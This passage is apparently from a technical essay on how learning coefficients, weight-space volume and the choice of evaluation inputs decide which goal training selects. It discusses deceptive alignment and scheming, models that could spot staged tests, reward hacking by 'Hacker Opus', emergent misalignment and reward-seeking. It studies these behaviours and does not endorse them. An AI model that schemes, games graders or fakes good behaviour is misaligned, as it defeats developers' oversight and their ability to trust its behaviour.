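The calculation assumes a uniform prior over a and c, each between −1.5 and 1.5. An agent counts as having a goal if its behavioural loss relative to that goal is at most 0.02. On the curve, c = 1 − a², so the loss is 2a⁴ relative to the right end and 2(a² − 1)² relative to the coin. An agent has the right-end goal if a is between −0.316 and 0.316, a width of 0.632. It has the coin goal if a is between 0.949 and 1.049 or between −1.049 and −0.949, a total width of 0.200.

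The right-end goal therefore covers about 3.2 times as much of the training-optimal set as the coin goal does (21% compared with 7%). The other 72% consists of agents with neither goal, such as one with a² = c = 1/2, which gives the coin and the right end equal weight. Lowering the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.0002 raises the ratio from about 3.2 to 10.

In many deployments the coin would usually be near the right end. If x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρ, the behavioural loss between two agents on the curve is (1 − ρ) times its value on independent inputs. In the table, the tolerance stays at 0.02 and only the correlation changes.

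| Correlation | λ at right end | λ at coin | Share with right-end goal | Share with coin goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 1 | 21% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 3/4 | 1 | 37% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 3/4 | 1 | 67% | 94% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.99, the coin goal has the larger share, and most agents count as having both goals. By this measure, the coin goal is more complex than the right-end goal on independent inputs but simpler on these correlated ones, although the model, the prior and the tolerance are the same. The learning coefficients do not change until the correlation reaches 1, because as the tolerance goes to zero, any difference between two agents eventually counts, however rarely the coin is away from the right end. Someone who cares how common the distinguishing inputs are should therefore report a volume at a stated tolerance as well as λ.

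All four rows use the same training inputs, so the same set of weights fits them in each row. The wider inputs determine which goal each of the resulting agents has.

Gradient descent need not find the goals in proportion to their volumes. If it starts from weights spread evenly over the same square and takes very small steps, 12% of runs end with the right-end goal (as defined on independent inputs) and 8% with the coin goal. The ratio is about 1.4, compared with 3.2 for the volumes, because each step changes a in proportion to its current size, so the runs do not end up evenly spread along the curve.

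No such calculation is available for larger networks. In September 2026 Levine listed a one-dimensional version of CoinRun as an open problem. A network with two layers learns by gradient descent to imitate optimal play, with the coin in a random place in a small share of training runs. The problem is to find the probability that the network moves right when the coin is somewhere else. The answer for linear policies depends on how the inputs encode the scene and not on the initial weights, but it was unknown for networks with a finite number of neurons, even two.

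### Measuring the volume of trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimate volumes for real networks and distinguish two kinds. The loss volume covers nearby weights that have low loss on labelled data. The KL volume covers nearby weights whose output probabilities have a low KL divergence from the trained network's. Two networks with equal scores but different mistakes can lie in the same loss region but not in the same KL region. The KL volume needs no labels, so a researcher can measure it on inputs whose right answer nobody knows.

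Their method starts at the trained network and moves through weight space in a random direction until the average KL divergence exceeds a limit. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the region's volume. Simple sampling badly underestimates the volume, because most of it lies in rare directions in which the region extends very far. They therefore use information the training algorithm has already gathered to sample those directions more often. This raised the estimates, though they say it is unclear how close the results are to the true volumes.

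For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability that random initial weights would fall within an average KL divergence of 0.01 from the trained model was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a complexity of about 1.2 billion bits. This probability shrank during training, as one would expect of a model that was learning more.

The Pythia figure comes from 20 passages of text totaling 10,926 tokens. Requiring the networks to stay equally close on a second collection of prompts as well could reduce the volume but not increase it, and the reduction would be largest if the two collections exercised different abilities. Scherlis and Belrose suggest using narrow sets of inputs deliberately. For example, a model's volume on a set of mathematics problems might indicate how difficult the problems are for it.

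A small network that reads handwritten digits shows the effect of the inputs more directly. Several pixels were blank in every image that Scherlis and Belrose used for the comparison, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the network's behaviour on those images. The region of weights that produced the same behaviour therefore had infinite volume under a measure that counts all weight values equally. Scherlis and Belrose avoided this by measuring volume with the bell-shaped distribution of the initial weights, in which very large values are improbable.

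The unused weights on the blank corner pixels add nothing to the network's measured complexity, but they would if one of the test images had a mark in a corner. A network with a large weight on the marked pixel might then read a 3 as an 8, while one with a weight of zero would not. On the original images, both networks count as the same digit reader.

Volume on ordinary inputs can still give a hint of what a network does on other inputs. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally, along with a "poisoned" version that was also rewarded for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network did well on its ordinary training data but generalized worse. By the end of training it also had the smaller KL volume, which suggests it had learned something more complex.

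The difference in complexity appeared even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates could eventually help detect hidden behaviour. But this is a favourable case, because training had pushed the poisoned network to fail and there was a normal network to compare it with. The measurement shows that one network is more complex, but not which inputs would reveal the difference in behaviour.

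Scherlis and Belrose also varied the KL limit and found that the volume of Pythia fell with it at the rate expected if every weight contributed a squared term to the KL divergence. That would make the learning coefficient, λ, half the number of weights. Estimates based on training loss are usually well below that maximum. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the gap to their use of KL divergence or to the bell-shaped prior, which limits how much freely varying weights can add to the volume. Two researchers could therefore correctly report very different learning coefficients for the same model because they measured different things.

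### Regions and generalization

If each goal has its own region, models that generalize differently should lie in different parts of weight space. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this on text classifiers, including McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT. For two models with weights w_A and w_B, they calculated the loss of the intermediate networks

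αw_A + (1 − α)w_B, with α between 0 and 1.

The two models are linearly connected if the loss does not rise along this line, and separated by a barrier if it does. Juneja and colleagues first compared the five copies of BERT that did best on sentences where shared words are misleading with the five that did worst. The copies within each group were well connected to one another, but barriers separated the two groups.

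They then sorted all the copies into two clusters by the height of the barriers between them. A copy's cluster predicted how much it relied on shared words. Copies in the larger cluster relied on them less but tended to use another shortcut, based on the grammatical phrases two sentences share. The researchers also found clusters among models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and there a model's cluster predicted how it handled changes in word order.

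Juneja and colleagues calculated the barriers on ordinary held-out data, so the clusters do not depend on the stress test. Similarly, in the two-weight model, ordinary inputs determine the shape of the training-optimal set, and other inputs show what each part of it does. However, all the solutions in that model lie on one connected curve, so two solutions can have different goals without lying in separate regions.

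The clusters also differed significantly in accuracy on ordinary data, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the clusters by that difference instead. The result may not apply to every kind of model, because studies of image classifiers have mostly found a single connected region once the neurons are matched up.

Sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises around a solution, did not predict the copies' generalization well. A copy's position relative to other trained models predicted it better. This counts against using local flatness alone to predict what a model will do.

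Some of the question-comparing models moved from one cluster to the other late in training, but only if they were already near the boundary. Those near the centre of a cluster moved even closer to it. A developer might therefore be able to tell fairly early which rule a model will end up with, but would still need a stress test to find out how the models in each cluster behave.

#### Changing the data to change the goal

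Wang and Murfet tried to control which rule a model learns by changing its training data. Their models read strings of parentheses and decide whether every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one after it. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. "Nested" is the correct rule, and "Equal-Count" only checks that there are as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The training data contain no strings that distinguish the two rules, such as "))((", which Equal-Count accepts and Nested rejects.

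For models that had learned each rule, Wang and Murfet estimated how much λ would change if a given training string had more weight. They looked for strings whose effect on λ differed between the two rules and found two types. "Almost nested" strings would be correct without an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have an extra pair of either opening or closing parentheses, and tend to close parentheses before opening them.

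The researchers added more strings of each type to the training data and trained 100 new models on each version. The table gives the models' average accuracy on strings where the two rules disagree. A model that follows the Nested rule would score 100% on these strings, and one that follows the Equal-Count rule would score 0%.

| Training data | Average accuracy on distinguishing strings |
|---|---|
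| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. Both rules reject every string of either type, so none of the added data distinguished between them. Inputs on which the candidate goals agree can therefore change which goal a model learns, by changing how much of weight space each goal occupies.

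The estimates of λ explain only part of this result. Adding "almost nested" strings raised λ for models that followed Nested and hardly changed it for those that followed Equal-Count, as Wang and Murfet had predicted. They also expected "almost equal" strings to raise λ for Equal-Count, but λ fell for both rules, and fell further for Nested. The difference between the rules still moved in the intended direction, and more models learned Nested, but not for the reason they had expected. The result is also limited to small models and a task with two known rules.

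#### Rare patterns in the estimates

For large models, researchers estimate λ by taking random steps around the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) study these estimates for models of text. They break the distribution of text into patterns, which they call modes, and rank them by strength. Under their assumptions, modes below a certain strength have almost no effect on the estimate, so it describes a simplified distribution without those modes.

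The inverse temperature, an adjustable setting in the sampling method, controls the resolution of the estimates, which makes them more like a finite-tolerance measure than like the exact λ. In the two-weight model, the exact λ reflects any inputs that distinguish two goals, even very rare ones. If such inputs form a weak pattern in a language model's data, an estimate could miss them and give both goals the same complexity.

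### Skalse's criticism and the replies

These measurements are relevant to a model's goals only if low values of λ are connected to the behaviour a network learns. Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not establish this connection. Which functions have a low λ depends on how a model maps its weights to functions, and Watanabe's theorems apply to many such mappings. A badly designed model can satisfy all the theorems' assumptions and still favour implausible functions when it has little data.

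If the output of the two-weight model were instead a·x₁ + c²·x₂, λ on independent inputs would be 3/4 at the coin and 1 at the right end, the reverse of the earlier values. The goals and inputs are unchanged, so λ cannot be measuring the complexity of the goals by themselves.

Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. The only training point is x = 1, y = 1, which many polynomials fit, including the constant 1 and x⁴. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ because its parameters can change in many ways without changing the function, although it is a less natural guess than simpler polynomials.

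Calculating λ gives a different result. On the single training point, the loss depends only on the polynomial's value at x = 1, so λ is 1/2 at every solution. On a set of inputs large enough to determine the whole polynomial, each of its five coefficients contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2 at every solution. The example therefore fails, but the modified two-weight model supports the same conclusion. In the discussion below the post, Murfet was unsure which polynomial had the lower λ, and accepted that someone could construct a model in which a less simple function had the lower λ.

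Murfet replied that λ measures how much information a particular model needs in order to refine weights that are already nearly right, and that it was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in isolation. Murfet also thought singular learning theory came close to explaining how a model with more weights than training examples can generalize at all, but agreed that it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

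Other participants gave reasons to expect simpler functions to have a lower λ in neural networks. Suppose a network with three neurons in its hidden layer generates the data, and a network with four learns from them. The learner has one more neuron than it needs, so it can change some of its weights freely without changing the function, which lowers λ. If the data came from a four-neuron network, the learner would need every neuron and could change its weights less freely. A function that needs fewer neurons, and so is simpler in an ordinary sense, would then have a lower λ.

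Skalse agreed that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but considered this an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theory. Skalse preferred to study directly how networks turn weights into functions, citing evidence that simple functions take up exponentially more of weight space and that gradient descent is roughly like choosing random weights that fit the data. This approach also depends on the choice of inputs, because it distinguishes functions by comparing them on some set of inputs. If the coin is at the right end in all of them, the approach will give "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" the same complexity, as λ does.

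They also disagreed about how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning. Skalse thought the difference was minor, Murfet suspected it was larger, and another participant argued that people underestimate it. The 1.4 and 3.2 in the two-weight model show that gradient descent and Bayesian learning can differ even in a model that small.

Levine adds that even if gradient descent did select solutions with low λ, the theory doesn't imply that those solutions would behave as intended. A shortcut that works on every training input may have the lowest λ. Finding that an unintended goal has a lower λ than the intended one is some reason to worry about that network and training procedure, but researchers should check the result with a different set of inputs and a different tolerance before relying on it.

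## What the choice does to arguments about which goal training selects

Several arguments about AI risk are about which goal training is likely to produce when different goals would lead to the same behaviour in training. They rely on one set of inputs to show that the models look alike and a wider set to show that their goals differ. Their conclusions can depend on how wide the second set is.

### Deceptive and aligned models

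In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training so that training will leave it free to pursue some other goal later. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, points out that such a model tries to act exactly as an aligned model would, so their behaviour in training doesn't show which is which. Inductive bias then determines which one training produces. Hubinger compares this to an image classifier trained on shapes that differ in both colour and form. The classifier could score perfectly using either feature, but it always learns colour.

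Hubinger assumes that training includes many situations designed to expose wrong goals. An agent that just runs to the end of a CoinRun level would fail in some of them, but three kinds of model would do well in all of them. An internally aligned model has the intended goal. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal and does what its developers want for now.

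A listener asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or weights. Hubinger usually means either the weights or the functions "over all inputs, not just the training data", except when discussing path dependence. Path dependence is the degree to which the course of a training run affects how the final model generalizes. To assess it, Hubinger treats models as having reached the same point once they behave alike in training, then asks whether they also behave alike outside training.

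These two standards are compatible. The three kinds of model are equivalent on the training inputs, so training scores cannot distinguish between them. But they differ on the set of all inputs, so one can still ask which is most likely. Someone who judged goals only on the training inputs could not express the worry about deceptive models, because a deceptive model would count as having the intended goal.

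The deployment distribution is a harder case. When another listener asked about models that keep learning while in use, Hubinger suggested counting everything as training until the model first has a chance to do catastrophic harm that nobody could correct in time. Much of ordinary use then counts as training, and the models differ only on inputs that give them a real opportunity to cause such harm. Because these inputs are rare, they would barely affect expected disagreement, and a worst-case comparison would distinguish the models only if it included one.

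Testers can stage a fake opportunity to misbehave. Hubinger expects this to expose some early deceptive models, but not later ones that can recognise the fake. Training a model to behave well in the staged situation might just make it more careful about when to misbehave. It would then match an aligned model on more inputs without having changed its goal.

Hubinger thinks training favours deceptive models whether or not path dependence is high. If it is high, the outcome depends on how much each change to the model improves its training performance. Making a rough goal match the intended one takes many small corrections, each improving performance less than the last. But if a model already understands how it is being trained, turning its rough goal into a long-term one immediately gives it a reason to do everything its developers want. Training then does little to change that goal, because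 any other long-term goal would produce the same training behaviour.

### Counting goals

If path dependence is low, Hubinger expects training to find the simplest solution, and estimates simplicity partly by counting. There is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goal, but a huge number of long-term goals would give a model a reason to deceive.

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in the report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a model that behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, distinguish two versions of the argument. In the strict version, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while schemers can have a wide range of goals. There are therefore "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to select one.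 The "hazy" version, which Carlsmith finds more convincing, is only that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason why training would avoid it.

The number of distinct goals depends heavily on which inputs are used to compare the models. Suppose there is one aligned model and 1,000 schemers, each with a different long-term goal. The schemers all behave well in training, seize control at the first real opportunity, and act differently from one another only once they have control. The table counts each distinct behaviour once.

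| Inputs that count | Distinct behaviours | Share that belong to schemers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | Cannot be separated |
| Training and the first opportunity | 2 | 1/2 |
| Training, the first opportunity and what follows | 1,001 | 1,000/1,001 |

The last step raises the share from 50% to 99.9% by including situations that arise only after the schemers have taken control. Nothing about training has changed, so these shares cannot all be the probability that training produces a schemer.

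### The overfitting reply

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to every training problem. Almost all of these functions fail on nearly every other problem, but the trained networks still generalize.

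Networks that fail to generalize also exist in weight space. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although it passed close to many of the bad solutions.

They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we know of no reason to favour one. Those probabilities depend on how one divides the outcomes, as the table of schemers shows.

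In the addition example, comparing functions on fewer inputs would not fix the counting argument. If all the functions that fit the training problems were equally likely, the chance of a correct answer to any new problem would be 1 in 19,999, whether we compared the functions on one new problem or on all of them. Treating the functions as equally likely means that training gives no information about the answers to new problems.

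This objection is strong against the strict argument but weaker against the hazy one. We know from tests on held-out data that networks generalize. A capable schemer would also do well on those tests, so they are little evidence about what a model would do with a real opportunity to seize control.

### Counting weight settings

In the discussion of the essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions does not work, but said we should count weight settings or programs instead. Many more of these implement a simple function than a complex one, because a short program leaves room for extra bits that do nothing.

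For example, suppose every program is 100 bits long. A simple rule that fits the data takes 20 bits, which leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ programs follow the rule. A program that memorises the data needs 30 bits to do so, plus one bit for each new input to specify an arbitrary output.

| New inputs | Ways to choose their outputs | Programs for each way | Programs that memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2¹⁰ | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁷⁰ |
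| 40 | 2⁴⁰ | 2³⁰ | 2⁷⁰ |

The simple rule has 1,024 times as many programs as memorisation in both cases. Adding inputs divides the memorising programs among more functions but does not create more programs. This answers the objection about overfitting and removes the jump from 50% to 99.9% in the schemer example.

The choice of inputs can change whether a model counts as a schemer, even though its weights stay the same. For example, a model that would seize control only after reading one particular 50-digit number counts as a schemer if we compare models on everything a user could type, but not if we compare them only on what users are likely to type.

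The weight count also does not show that schemers are more common. Hubinger argues for that from simplicity. All three kinds of model need to know about the world and be able to plan. An aligned model must also store the intended goal, or a reliable way to find it, while a schemer can store any simple long-term goal and work out what its developers want as it goes along. If storing the intended goal took 10 more bits, schemers would have about 1,000 times as many weight settings. Hubinger says the real difference is unknown and could be 10 bits or 10,000.

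Another participant objected that Hubinger's talk had counted only one internally aligned model, although many weight settings give the same function. Hubinger explained that the talk was a high-level summary. The participant also pointed out that nobody knows enough about how weights map to behaviour to do the count for real networks. This is the main weakness of the revised argument, because its conclusion depends on that count.

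Belrose and Pope also reject arguments from simplicity. They note that an overfitting network could give a constant output outside the training set, which seems simpler than generalising correctly, but it would still have to memorise the training data and recognise new inputs. A schemer likewise has to recognise when an opportunity is real, so a fair comparison would include the complexity this adds.

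A preference for fast computation may favour aligned models. Hubinger accepts that a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning, because it must work out on each task that behaving well serves its long-term goal. During training, this reasoning does not improve its outputs. But Hubinger doubts that the preference is strong enough to prevent deception, since the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to generalize badly.

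### Adding distinguishing inputs to training

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited CoinRun as evidence against the counting argument. When the coin was in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to seek it, even though many strange rules would also have fitted their training. The commenter inferred that the strange rules were more complicated than the intended one.

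Another commenter replied that this works only for models that do not scheme. Suppose 1,000 wrong goals fit the training data, and each new kind of distinguishing input rules out half of those that remain, so that about one is left after ten kinds. If a model with any of these goals would understand its situation and behave well on purpose, the new inputs rule out none of them. By this argument, we can learn little about schemers from the CoinRun result, or about CoinRun agents from counting the goals that fit the training data.

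Much of the dispute is therefore about whether training produces models that plan in this way. Counting goals cannot settle that, because whoever does the counting assumes that such models are among the candidates.

### Doubts about fixed inner goals

Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right things to count. Carlsmith describes a picture, implicit in some discussions of scheming, in which a model has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that achieves its goals. Training could then fill the slot with any of many goals. Belrose and Pope instead favour goal reductionism, the view that describing a system's goals summarises patterns in its behaviour. On this view, a model learns many habits that different situations activate, and describing them as one goal may or may not be useful.

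They give two main reasons to doubt that training would produce a separate goal slot. Machinery that could serve any goal would have to keep information that the current goal doesn't need, and it could not take shortcuts that suit a particular task. Networks trained as a whole for one task also usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts.

Even an explicit internal objective may not predict what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Generating more plans would make the system more likely to find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as constantly cleaning an operating room and never operating. It would not make the system plot to prevent lawsuits.

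Belrose and Pope use two standards for having the right goal. In the main text, they discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, which are usually the same things where frogs live. Here they use the deployment standard. They think the question need not have an exact answer, and that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet. In a footnote, they say that a goal cannot change unless behaviour changes in some possible scenario, and this standard covers a much larger set of inputs.

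A schemer that never gets an opportunity meets the first standard but not the second. The first standard is reasonable for a frog whose surroundings change little, but riskier for an AI system whose developers cannot predict what opportunities it will have.

The sceptics are right that the counting argument needs goals to be fairly separate from the rest of a model, and there is little direct evidence that they are. But a model can have stable preferences without a separate part that holds a goal. In Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, a single score for each object predicted most choices between new pairs of objects. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside a model that lie between its inputs and its choice of words, without implying that the model feels desires. Researchers can ask which of these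 features training strengthens without assuming that a model has one fixed goal.

### A simpler goal that fits slightly worse

The arguments so far compare models that do equally well in training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training can select a simple, misaligned solution over an aligned one that fits the data better. For example, a developer might write thousands of pages of rules that only the intended behaviour satisfies completely, but a shortcut that works in nearly every case could be much simpler.

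They use the free-energy formula, in which a Bayesian learner weighs loss against the learning coefficient λ. If n is the number of training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simpler solution is roughly

(λ gap) × log n − (loss gap) × n.

Suppose the simpler solution's loss is higher by 0.00001 and its λ is lower by 1. The table compares the two terms and shows the resulting odds. The last column assumes the two solutions fit equally well.

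| Training examples | Cost of worse fit | Benefit of lower λ | Odds for the simpler solution | Odds if both fit equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 11.5 | 37,000 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 13.8 | 45 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 16.1 | 1 to 10³⁶ | 10,000,000 to 1 |

The simpler solution is more likely up to about 1.4 million examples, after which the other solution's better fit outweighs its complexity. If both fit the data equally well, the simpler solution remains more likely however much data there is, and each tenfold increase in data multiplies its odds relative to the other by ten. More data therefore corrects a shortcut only if the shortcut gets some of the added examples wrong.

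A loss gap of 0.00001 could arise if one training input in 100,000 distinguished the two solutions and the simpler one had a loss higher by 1 on each such input. If these inputs were ten times as common, the change would come at about 117,000 examples instead of 1.4 million, assuming the λ gap stayed the same. It may not, because λ also depends on the training distribution. Inputs that matter only in deployment or in some imagined situation would change neither the loss gap nor the λ gap unless developers trained on them.

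These figures are rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms, including one that grows like log log n. At a million examples, log log n is about 2.6, so the omitted terms could change or even reverse the odds of 45 to 1. They could not plausibly reverse the result at ten million examples.

Gradient descent can follow a similar pattern. In an experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, small networks built like language models first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to one with a higher λ, much as a Bayesian learner would with more data. The earlier, simpler solution generalized, while the later, more complex one had memorized its training tasks. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on which goal is simpler.

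### Narrow training and broad changes

Emergent misalignment is a real case in which a narrow solution and a broad one fit the same data. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Owain Evans and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code. The model could have learned to do only that, but it also suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines and recommended theft and violence as ways to make money. In a later experiment, training a model to use 19th-century names for birds made it express 19th-century views about women.

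"Write insecure code" and "be harmful in general" are the same goal on the fine-tuning inputs. After fine-tuning, the models' answers to other questions changed in a recognisable direction. If all functions were equally likely, those answers would have been arbitrary, so the result supports Belrose and Pope's objection to counts that make this assumption. It also shows that the kind of generalization that makes networks useful can spread an unwanted trait.

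Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI reports that training on beneficial behaviour produced gains outside the training domains. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, adding a small share of data on beneficial behaviour to reinforcement learning improved results on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health data alone improved results on tests of deception and of cheating for reward, and training without health or science data improved results on health tests.

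What a model has already learned can determine which broad solution it adopts. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues with two identical models. One read documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to pro-American values, and the other read documents that attributed them to affordability. Both then trained on the same examples of those preferences. The first became more pro-American on policy questions, while the second came to prefer accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

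A comparison on the cheese examples would have missed this difference. The difference also suggests that counting randomly chosen weights is the wrong approach for fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already associates some behaviours with others. The relevant question is which solutions are easy to reach from that model. The researchers have not tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

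Other changes appear only in some situations. Astral Codex Ten also describes Hacker Opus, a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers trained on the worst reinforcement learning environments they could find. The model often hacked and cheated on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave on such tests by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

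Hacker Opus and the ordinary version might therefore count as equivalent on those alignment tests, but they behave differently when a grader is visible. Goal reductionists would expect this dependence on context. It does not show that the model lacks a goal, because a model that cared only about grades might behave the same way. These experiments also do not explain why training on insecure code caused a broad change and training on graded tasks a limited one.

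### Which traits reinforcement learning selects

Some researchers now directly study how traits become more or less common during training. According to *Physics of RL*, the behavioural selection model from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research starts from the idea that patterns of thinking associated with high reward will become more common during reinforcement learning.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this idea an exact form. Let s measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes that output's probability. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

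ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. For example, suppose half of a model's outputs flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering output by 1.1 and of each other output by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, and the share of flattering outputs rises from 50% to 55%. The reward need not mention flattery.

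The biologist George Price derived the same equation for natural selection. It holds for any trait scored from the prompt and the output alone. Traits inside the model can require a second term, because the same output may score differently as the model changes.

Both T and the covariance are averages over a stated set of prompts. If two goals produce the same outputs on those prompts, no score based on the outputs can show which goal is spreading. Soubki and colleagues therefore measured traits on prompts that were not used in training.

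In their main experiment, a model with half a billion weights answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the training hints were right, then measured how much wrong hints influenced the model on a fixed set of 512 questions. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

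When half the hints are wrong, half of the training inputs distinguish "follow the hint" from "give the correct answer". That was not enough to train the intended behaviour, although distinguishing inputs in 2% of levels had made a large difference in CoinRun. This is probably because arithmetic is hard for a small model to learn, while copying a hint is easy and is rewarded half the time. The number of distinguishing inputs that training needs seems to depend on how hard the intended behaviour is to learn.

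Researchers need the model from after the training step to calculate ω, so they can use the equation to explain a change but not to predict it. Selection also cannot spread a trait that never appears. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait linked to reward could not increase if none of the available outputs showed it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly points out that reward can evaluate only the behaviour that a model tries. The research group Geodesic has used a toy model to study how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, including "rich-get-richer" effects.

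#### Varied training and reward-seeking

When two patterns earn equal reward, other differences can determine which one training selects. *Physics of RL* examines this in a mathematical toy model. In each attempt at a task, an agent either reasons about how to get reward (reward-seeking) or uses a local skill that needs no such reasoning. Both can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the agent uses it. In a single environment, training selects reward-seeking if it starts out more effective and the local skill does not catch up too quickly, or if it improves much faster than the local skill.

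More environments can help reward-seeking because what the agent learns in one may carry over to others. Suppose developers divide a fixed amount of training equally among 100 environments. A skill that does not transfer gets 1% of the training. If a tenth of what the agent learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over to each of the others, reward-seeking gets the equivalent of 1% + 99 × 0.1% = 10.9% in every environment. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win with enough environments, even if it is very rare at first.

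The result depends on strong assumptions, such as that improving a local skill does not help the agent when it reasons about reward, and that every attempt is either wholly reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all. *Physics of RL* advises against taking the details too seriously.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

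Adding more kinds of training input, as is usually advised, may not separate the intended goal from reward-seeking. Variety rules out goals that work only in some environments, as it did in CoinRun, but these two goals may both work in all of them. Separating them would require inputs on which the reward differs from what the developers want, and on those inputs the reward favours the reward-seeker. If a developer notices such an input and corrects the reward, the two goals then agree on that input too.

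Reward-seeking and scheming also need separate treatment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers models that pursue reward or whatever else makes training favour them. These models and schemers both have one goal that applies everywhere, so varied training might strengthen either. But a schemer also needs to reason about when behaving well no longer serves its long-term goal, so that it can stop. If the model never uses that reasoning during training, it might lose it and simply seek reward.

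This is a reason to doubt that schemers would be as common as the counting argument suggests, though unused reasoning might survive if nothing in training removes it. Højmark and colleagues found a growing preference for the grader in successive versions of o3. This fits the prediction about reward-seeking, but it does not show whether the model valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.
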